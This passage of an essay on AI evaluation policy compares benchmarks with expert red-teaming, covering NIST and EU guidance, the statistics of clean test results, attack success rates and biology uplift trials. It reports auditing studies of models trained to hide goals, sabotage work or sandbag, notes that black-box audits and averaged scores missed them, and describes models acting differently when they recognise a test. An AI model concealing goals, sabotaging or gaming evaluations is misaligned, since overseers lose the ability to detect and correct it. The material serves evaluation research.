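- assessment by experts in a subject
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a new field that tries models on long, messy tasks in realistic settings

The Network considers these important and may cover them later. It directs readers to other groups' guides for agents, uplift studies and open-world evaluations, but recommends nothing for red-teaming or expert assessment. The guide's "open-ended evaluations" are test items with many possible correct answers, which a grader marks against a written scheme, so they aren't open-ended testing in the usual sense.

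The Network also warns that the decision to automate can create "selection pressure" towards whatever a machine can easily score, so that evaluators end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they care about. It wants them to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, to check a sample of automated grades against human ones, and to use automated tests alongside other methods. Evaluators would face this pressure even without a regulator, because it comes from automation, and software is cheaper than experts.

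Elicitation is less at risk of displacement than red-teaming. The Network tells evaluators to use most test items to draw out the model's abilities, with a few for experimenting by hand and 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% are for the reported score. The Network also accepts that prompts may have to differ between models to find the most each can do, even though that makes the comparison less strict. This is still elicitation on a fixed set of tasks, but it's hard to read the guide as official pressure to do less elicitation.

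The guide will probably affect new evaluators most. The Network expects automated tests to be among the first they run, and it acknowledges that many of them will be short of money. They now have official step-by-step instructions for automated tests but none for expert panels. However, a new firm without a virologist couldn't have run a virology panel anyway, so its benchmark work may add to other evaluation work rather than displace it. Displacement is more plausible where a firm could have hired a virologist but hired another engineer instead.

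The United States had also started with benchmarks. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, which it described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the draft, accepted comments until 31 March, and doesn't seem to have issued a final version since. The Network was still linking to the initial draft in July. CAISI chose benchmarks because they are common and suit organisations with little time, expertise or money. It accepted that they can't meet every objective, asked when other methods would be more useful, and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation.

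Other work at NIST has also focused on benchmarks. NIST AI 800-3 offers statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, with data from 22 models on three question sets. NIST has set up a voluntary programme to test models on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But in 2025 NIST published an outline for a broader document meant to help people design tests that suit a particular system.

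Some commenters on AI 800-2 wanted benchmarks to measure more. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers found that an agent often succeeds at a task once and fails at it the next time. They want evaluators to repeat every task (they use five runs), reword the instructions and introduce technical faults, all of which they think fits naturally within automated benchmarking. A regulator who followed this advice would get better standard tests and probably more of them. The researchers also asked for full transcripts, because their own transcripts from a customer-service test showed that the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the final scores did not show.

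The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups asked for a wider range of methods. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommended human review, red-teaming and field testing for high-stakes uses such as housing and lending. NFHA had tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, and its automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompts that people found when they read the raw data.

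The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group, suggests how companies could come under pressure to follow a voluntary guide. The group observed that evaluation results are increasingly used for credentials, legal compliance and insurance, and it wanted NIST to address evaluation for certification. If an insurer asks whether a company followed AI 800-2, the company has a financial reason to do what the guide covers, whatever NIST intended. CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, and the ones that respondents posted online themselves can't show what most respondents wanted.

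### What the AI Office bought

A tender is better evidence than a guide because it involves money. The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, subtitled "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", invited contractors to help the AI Office enforce the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Four lots covered the risks named in the Code, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a fifth covered risks to society more broadly. The sixth paid for software, cloud support and methods for running benchmarks on agents.

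Contractors for the five risk lots had similar tasks. They would hold workshops to produce risk models and thresholds, build new evaluation tools that only the Commission could see, bring existing public tests into the same framework, and write a reference procedure and a reporting template. They would also brief the AI Office regularly on new developments and carry out complex evaluations, including red-teaming and uplift studies, on demand.

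The AI Office did buy open-ended work, but on different terms. The contractor has to deliver a reporting template, while a red-teaming exercise happens only if the AI Office orders one. An office with too few staff may find it easier to use the tools it already has than to order an exercise. The notice doesn't show how much of the money went to each kind of work.

The winners describe the work differently. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI and its partners will spend three years on the CBRN lot, with red-teaming as one of four main activities. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, which won the contract for risks to society, plans to build risk models, tailored evaluations and a technical compliance toolkit by the end of 2028, with ad hoc evaluations "as required".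 Its description is closer to the notice's pattern of fixed products first and open-ended work on request.

Money from these contracts also reaches the specialists who do open-ended work. SecureBio (2026), which does both kinds of testing, called its part in FAR.AI's consortium its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged AI safety groups to bid for such work. Funders clearly do change what evaluators work on. But none of these announcements mentions work that an organisation gave up to take the contract, so they can't show whether the new work replaced anything.

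The sums are also small. The LessWrong post listed €1.8 million for the CBRN lot. Split among the six organisations in FAR.AI's team over three years, that is about €100,000 a year for each organisation, enough to pay for roughly one specialist. That much could change the priorities of a small non-profit, but it is very unlikely to pull a large AI company away from red-teaming.

### Benchmarks came before the rules

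Machine learning has relied on benchmarks since its early days, as noted in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Researchers used image sets such as CIFAR-10 (2009) to find out whose method worked best, long before any regulator wanted to see the results. A benchmark costs little to run, and a higher score is easy to publish.

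In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well this inheritance fits the EU's new rules. They selected five benchmarks relevant to the Code from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. The researchers checked a language model's classifications against a sample labelled by people, then used the model to sort the questions by the dangerous capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code.

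On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and BBQ, which tests social bias, supply 89% of the questions. MMLU's own test has only about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 MMLU questions in the study are probably practice material distributed with it. "Zero coverage" also describes only the six general benchmarks in the final sample. Companies ran other tests for dangerous abilities, including SecureBio's, which the study's survey of company documents found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic but which are not among the six.

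Regulators can't have caused the field to cluster around general knowledge and bias, because five of the six benchmarks are from 2022 or earlier, while the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and the Code followed in 2025. If anything, the Code pushes companies away from these benchmarks, because it covers dangers that they don't measure. A company that needs evidence about self-replication has to build a new test or have people investigate. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks can't provide enough evidence on their own.

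Governments have also done a good deal of red-teaming themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI had therefore been doing open-ended testing only months before it wrote a benchmark guide in 2026, which suggests that the subject of an official guide is a poor indicator of how an institute spends its time. CAISI may have started with benchmarks because instructions for running them are easier to write.

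### What companies promise in writing

If regulators' preference for checkable tests had already reshaped company policy, companies' safety frameworks should consist mostly of measurable thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. A score of 0% meant that the company didn't mention the subject, and 10% meant that it barely acknowledged it.

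All 12 companies scored 10% or less on committing to look for previously unknown risks, for example through open-ended red-teaming. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 noted that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for finding any. These scores are weak evidence for displacement, because eight of the 12 also scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds. Those eight used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft but removed them from the final version. Its model Grok 4 had exceeded the cyber thresholds.

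So most companies had not committed to either open-ended searching or numbers, apparently because either promise would limit their freedom to decide later. California's penalties for breaking a framework may push some companies towards promising named tests, but could lead others to make every promise vaguer.

Elicitation again scored higher than other open-ended work. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it ensures that its testing matches what real attackers could get out of the model, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%. But five companies scored 0%, so this kind of commitment varies widely between companies.

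Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed only the frameworks, so a company that did excellent red-teaming but left it out of its framework got no credit. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had continued. Its later system card for Mythos 5.1 shows that it used expert red-teaming, so a company with a low score may still do a lot of this work. The scores also provide little evidence about the effect of EU enforcement, since the reviewers used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which predates the Code.

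### Whether standards help the science mature

Many evaluators want standards. Apollo Research argued in its 2024 essay that evaluation was "much more an art than a science" and had to become more rigorous before anybody could base important decisions on it. It cited one study in which small changes to a prompt's format altered a model's performance by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo had in mind companies that contest a decision in court, where a lawyer could easily challenge a test that depends so much on formatting.

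Apollo compared the future of AI evaluation with the history of aviation. Pioneers first explored how to make planes fly at all. From about 1920 to 1950, the groups involved agreed on informal norms. After about 1960, statistics and detailed regulation supported formal standards, and aviation was "ready for law". On this view, standards come from exploratory work, so demand for good standards gives people a reason to fund that work, and C₁₂ in the two-task model would be negative.

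Some evidence suggests that demand for standard tests can also create demand for exploratory work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition run by the company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and the organisers turned the best attacks into a benchmark. They couldn't have written those test items without the open-ended attacks. But a regulator who wanted only the benchmark might pay for one competition and reuse its results for years, without funding further exploration.

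Apollo does red-teaming and interpretability research itself, so it has reason to care if standards crowd them out. Yet Apollo Research told NIST that clear guidance and standards help small businesses compete and reduce the risk for investors. (An evaluation organisation also stands to gain customers from clear standards, so this isn't disinterested testimony.)

Other researchers mostly agreed with the aim of Apollo's essay and disputed the details. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded it but worried about duplicating existing work. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *We need a science of evals*, wanted to separate tests of what models can do from other kinds, and Apollo somewhat agreed that it should define subcategories. The distinction matters for displacement because if capability benchmarks become "ready for law" ten years before propensity tests, which measure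 what models tend to do, regulators will count only the capability benchmarks during those ten years.

Standards could also improve work outside benchmarking. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that benchmarks, leaderboards and audits, even together, don't provide a robust system of evaluation, and it cites software engineering as a precedent for agreeing on rules for experiments. A regulator who adopted such rules would create demand for trials with human participants, which are slow, expensive and very different from a set of questions. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) criticises red-teaming as well as benchmarks, because red-teamers often fail to record what they set out to test, which makes their claims hard to verify. A reporting rule would do little harm if it discouraged only red-teaming that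 lacks such records.

The better objection to Apollo's argument is that standards may be coming too early. Aviation took about sixty years to go from its first planes to mature standards. The EU required "standardised protocols" in a law that entered into force the same year Apollo called the field nascent. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns of "premature convergence" on a few protocols or test environments. Once many groups share the same simulated user or AI judge, its quirks start to define success. The paper proposes standardising logs, reports and the tools for replaying a test, while keeping the test environments varied. Officials would then have much of what they need to check a result, and evaluators would have less reason to give up their own methods.

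### How much of this regulators caused

AI companies have their own reasons to sustain the preference for benchmarks, which regulators did not create. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that these companies design and market evaluations, then describe them in the language of formal standards so that their own expertise looks like a legitimate basis for policy. Real technical standards normally depend on agreement among experts, which many benchmarks lack. If this is right, officials ask for benchmarks partly because companies have told them that benchmarks are the way to measure safety.

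Abdu and Jacobs are mainly concerned that authority is moving from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection to specialists in AI. That could happen even if nobody's working hours changed. A company might keep its panel of virologists but pay less attention to them once it treated a benchmark as settling the question. Counting the days spent on each kind of work would not show this shift.

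Regulators wrote their first guides about automated tests, which probably affects what new evaluators learn to do. In the EU, they contracted for tests and templates as definite products, and for red-teaming mostly as an option. These choices make a relative shift towards standard tests likely among evaluators who depend on government contracts or guidance. There is no comparable evidence that regulators have reduced the total amount of open-ended work, and the EU contracts have almost certainly paid for some that wouldn't have happened otherwise. At the large companies, regulators' demand for standard tests could either increase or reduce open-ended work.

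Two official decisions could change this fairly soon. The first is what qualifications and independence the European Commission's AI Office will require of outside evaluators of the most capable models under the Code, a question it put to experts in *Call for participants* (2026). Requiring certified procedures would make it easier for a benchmarking firm to qualify than for three experienced chemists, while requiring subject expertise would favor the chemists. The second is how often the AI Office orders the red-teaming that its contractors have agreed to do on demand, since what it pays for will show what it rewards much better than the wording of the tender does.

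## What a fixed test can show and what expert probing can show

Whether shifting from expert probing to fixed tests would do harm depends on what each can show that the other can't. A good way to compare them is by their clean results, meaning test runs in which evaluators saw no failure. Both a question set and a red team can produce a clean result, and it's possible to calculate how much each should reassure an official.

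### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of some kind of request. If evaluators try n independent requests of that kind, the chance that they see no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

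AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answers all of them harmlessly probably has a failure rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. But at that rate, a million similar requests could still produce up to 5,700 harmful answers. That might be tolerable if the answers were insults, but not if they were working instructions for a weapon.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't, because benchmark developers write many prompts from the same template. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If each template supplies 25 prompts and the answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts falls by a factor of 3.4, from 520 to roughly 150, and the upper bound rises to about 2%.

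Even the number of trials can be unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. That suggests a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, and nobody can calculate it from the card.

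The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set.

Attackers may not ask questions like those in the benchmarks. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But most of those messages came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it's unclear how well the benchmarks represent attackers.

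### How far a clean result should change a suspicion

An official usually starts with some suspicion about a model and wants to know how far a clean result should reduce it. Suppose the model is either unsafe, with a failure rate of p₁, or acceptable, with a lower rate of p₀. A clean result has a chance of (1 − p₁)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p₀)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

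Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The official multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio Λ. A Λ of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a Λ near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the figures are easy to check. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, the unsafe model would produce a clean result on a 520-prompt test 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1%. Λ, the ratio of the two, is therefore 0.77. After a clean result, an official who had thought the model 50% likely to be unsafe should think it 44% likely.

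If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chances of a clean result are about 0.5% and 7.4%, and their ratio, Λ, is 0.073. A clean result should then lower the official's 50% to 7%. The 520 prompts therefore provide good evidence about fairly common failures but almost none about rare ones.

More prompts help, but a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. To cut the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of ten, evaluators need 458 prompts with no failures if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, 4,602 if it fails on 0.1%, and 46,049 if it fails on 0.01%. These figures assume that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

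A regulator can work out how far testing must lower the odds that a model is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator should approve a release only once those odds are down to 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, but 92,097 if it fails on 0.01%. Kaur doesn't claim that the failure rate for any particular weapons risk is this low, only that nobody has ruled it out.

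Comparing two models takes more prompts than ruling out common failures in one. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. Regulators who want fixed tests mainly to compare companies may therefore find that a set large enough to reassure them about one model is far too small to show which of two is safer.

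### One campaign or hundreds of prompts

The same formula works for a red team if the whole campaign counts as one trial. An expert who asks 100 questions, choosing each one after reading the previous answer, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial requires another team to start without knowing what the first one tried.

Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign gets something harmful out of an unsafe model, and q₀ the same chance for an acceptable one. Skilled testers can get something harmful out of many models, so q₀ may be well above zero. If a campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

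With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds, so a ratio of one ninth equals log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Getting the same evidence from a benchmark takes roughly 4,400 clean prompts if the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

Much depends on those two percentages, as the following table shows. The last row is an addition to Kaur's cases.

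| Test that finds nothing | Chance of a failure if unsafe | Chance if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | A 50% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 1% per prompt | 0.5% per prompt | 0.073 | 7% |
| 520 prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.77 | 44% |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| One campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| One campaign | 30% | 10% | 0.78 | 44% |

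A red team that breaks nearly every model is a poor judge of which ones are unsafe. And if a weak team that finds only 30% of faults reports none, that result is no more reassuring about a rare failure than a clean run of 520 prompts. So a clean result from experts can be much better evidence of safety than a clean benchmark result, or no better, depending on how many of the faults the team finds.

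Experts have a clearer advantage when they find something. One confirmed working attack is enough to show that a model can produce one, while no number of harmless answers can rule that out. If the team's method of confirming its findings lets through a false one 5% of the time, a confirmed finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 20.

A single failure on a benchmark can be evidence that a model has the lower of two possible failure rates. Suppose an official is trying to tell whether a model's rate is 1% or 0.5%. In 520 answers, the official should expect about five harmful ones at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. This reasoning suits a common, minor harm, where the rate is what matters, but it would make little sense if the one harmful answer were a working weapon design.

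### Trying red teams on models with known faults

The 90% and 10% are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody knows the real figures for any particular red team. The only way to measure them is to test the team on some models with a known fault and some without. Kaur observes that AI companies routinely build suitable faulty models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

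Anthropic ran one such trial in 2025. Its researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that companies use in training, rather than to please its users. They taught it that these scorers had 52 biases, all invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate even where it didn't belong. They then trained it to hide its aim from anyone who asked.

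According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three of them had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and that team failed to find the aim despite extensive efforts.

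The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same aim in an open model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), simple methods that relied only on the model's output failed to reveal it. Experts with only a customer's access to a model may therefore have a much lower q₁ than they would with its weights and training data.

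Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers, told VentureBeat that a company might one day give a model to the people best at finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would provide "some assurance". The exercise is too small to show how much assurance. If each team with full access had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty, so q₁ with full access could be that low. The fourth team's single failure is even weaker evidence, because a team with a 95% chance of success would also fail one time in twenty. All four teams examined the same model with the same planted aim, and none examined a harmless model, so the exercise doesn't show how often they would raise a false alarm.

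A later exercise did include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. But catching all three saboteurs is again consistent with a q₁ of only 37%, and raising no false alarms on the two harmless models is consistent with a q₀ as high as 78%. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, whereas real ones might.

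The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages hid it among many other, milder kinds of misbehaviour. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An official who had received only the averages, which are the most legible part of the results, would have cleared two saboteurs. (All five models misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does in its public version. Compared with that version, the saboteurs' averages would have stood out, but so would those of the harmless models.)

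False alarms can also be common. In the first phase of a blind exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives practical reasons why human red teams are hard to measure. People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, they vary in skill, and there are too few experts for a large sample. Researchers can rerun an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In 13% of its runs, an agent with a range of investigative tools found the aim that Anthropic had planted in Claude. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs.

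These are at least real estimates of q₁, and they are low. Even if such an agent never raised a false alarm, someone who thought a problem was 50% likely should still think it 47% likely after the agent found nothing, given the 13% success rate, or 37% likely given the 42% rate. The rates on a new problem could be even lower, because the researchers had used the same exercise to develop the agent.

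### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that got a model to misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of these rates, such as a regulator might make between companies, often have no sound basis. They argue that a comparison is sound only if the rates measure things worth comparing and measure them accurately.

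In one published comparison, a new attack on the model Llama 2 had a success rate of 89%, and an established attack had 31%. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the established attack got a single response. If a request works only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues turned up the randomness of a smaller Llama 2 model's answers and sent it plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no added attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

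Both ways of counting are valid, but the rates they produce are not comparable. A real attacker can try again, so an official who wants to know whether a determined person could get a harmful answer may well prefer the best of 392. To find out how often the model fails on a single try, the official needs the other figure.

Marking errors can distort results even if everyone counts the same way. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer exactly half the time, and an automated judge marks 80% of the answers correctly for both. With the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 0.60. The second model looks less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

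This happens in real research too. One team noticed that its judges often mistook a certain kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

The requests in a test may not be harmful. A large comparison of attacks used ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly fine in two. An official who saw only the attacks' high success rate would conclude that OpenAI's models were not following its policy.

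All of these problems can affect a fixed list of attacks as easily as a red team. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize red-teaming as a source of comparable numbers, but they accept that it can also serve as an "existence proof", which doesn't require a success rate. A regulator who required every red team to report a success rate could therefore get figures that support few comparisons, and could give experts a reason to favor attacks that are easy to count.

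### The same prompts or the best prompts

A common procedure could fix the number of tries and the marking rules, but it couldn't ensure that the same prompts suit every model equally well. A model that needs different prompts will seem less capable than it is. The International Network's guide to automated tests therefore accepts that prompts may have to differ between models. But a difference in scores may then come from how much effort or skill the evaluators put into finding good prompts for each model.

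Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* how much the choice of method can matter. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and gave an AI investigator ten guesses to identify it. The investigator could only chat with the model in the basic set-up, but in another it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, a tool that develops written scenarios into longer exchanges with a model.

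| Hidden behaviour | Found by chat alone | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal Welfare" | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| "Defer To Users" | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |

No single procedure was close to the best for every model. A regulator who looked only at the overall figures might require chat alone throughout. Evaluators would then find the "Defer To Users" behaviour in about a quarter of their attempts, although a method slightly worse overall found it nearly two-thirds of the time. The best single tool raised overall success to 58.0%, but most of the gain came from models whose hidden behaviour the researchers had instilled using written documents. The gain largely disappeared on the models they had trained hardest to hide their behaviour, using example conversations.

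This matters more for some decisions than for others. A threshold for dangerous capabilities concerns only the most that one model can do, so it hardly matters whether another company's model got different prompts. Comparability matters more under the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which depends partly on benchmark scores. If the prompts suit the earlier model better, the new model could be more capable yet score no higher.

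Evaluators could also give each model the same amount of effort, such as a fixed number of expert hours, and leave the prompts open. But experts differ in skill, so models given equal hours can still be probed very differently.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

In biology, a fixed test and a study of people using the models lead to different conclusions. Models, including Mythos 5.1, outscore human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Reflection reports that all 13 models it compared scored between 48.3% and 61% on a related test about pathogens that could be used as weapons, while experts scored 31%.

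These tests have limits. The VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions need images, so text-only results, such as Reflection's, cover only 107. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts scored on similar fixed tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and their colleagues. These conditions may have put the experts at a disadvantage, since a virologist with a failed experiment would probably ask colleagues first. The tests also don't require any hands-on lab work.

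*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, chosen partly for their VCT scores. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Those with models could use them however they liked, but assessors who didn't know which group participants were in judged the results against fixed criteria.

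The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with the models having cut people's chances by about three-quarters, multiplied them by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

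The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The arithmetic for clean results gives a rough idea of what "no significant effect" is worth here. If the models had really doubled the odds, the trial would still have missed it 64% of the time. If they had no effect, it would have found nothing about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so somebody who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still give the doubling a 40% chance. A tripling would fall to about 22%. (This uses only the lack of significance and ignores the estimate itself, which slightly favoured the group without models.)

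Other results from the trial were more favourable to the models. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, though that difference just missed significance. After seeing the data, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but this evidence is weaker than a result on the planned outcome would have been.

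The VCT and trial results are consistent, because a model's expert-level answers don't always help the people who read them, as in the Amazon and Nemesys Insights study. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer, which fits what the red-teamers found with Mythos 5.1. Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. They had four hours of training, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

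An official who relied on the VCT alone would probably have overestimated what these beginners could do with the models. The trial's headline result, however, could easily have been too reassuring on its own. The trial left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but its participants were also less practised with AI than a determined attacker might be. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

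The participants' chat logs may contain the most useful detail for judging a later model. The models gave workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. A newer model that no longer made those mistakes would remove a specific obstacle, and evaluators could check for that with a fixed set of cloning problems. Evaluators know to test for this because researchers read the participants' conversations with the models.

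## How test results are gamed

The calculations about clean results assumed that evaluators report every run and that a model behaves the same in a test as elsewhere. Gaming breaks these assumptions. Developers can choose which result to publish, evaluators can be lenient with a client, and some models now behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody trained them to.

### Trying until the model passes

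Under a rule like China's, at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 randomly drawn questions must be acceptable. A model whose true rate is 88% should fail, and it has only about a 2.7% chance of passing on a single sample.

If the company draws 20 independent samples, each with a 2.7% chance of passing, and reports only the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰, or 42%. With 50 samples, it's about 75%. The company hasn't changed the model or misstated any score. Another team that reran the winning sample would probably get about the same result, so a reproducibility check wouldn't catch the selective reporting.

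An official who knew about the 20 attempts could raise the pass mark to 91%, which would bring the chance of passing back down to about 3%. But a company that made one honest attempt with a better model, whose true rate was 92%, would then fail about 11% of the time, compared with less than 1% at the old mark. Requiring the company to report all 20 samples would be fairer, because their 20,000 answers are enough to estimate the model's true rate to within about half a percentage point.

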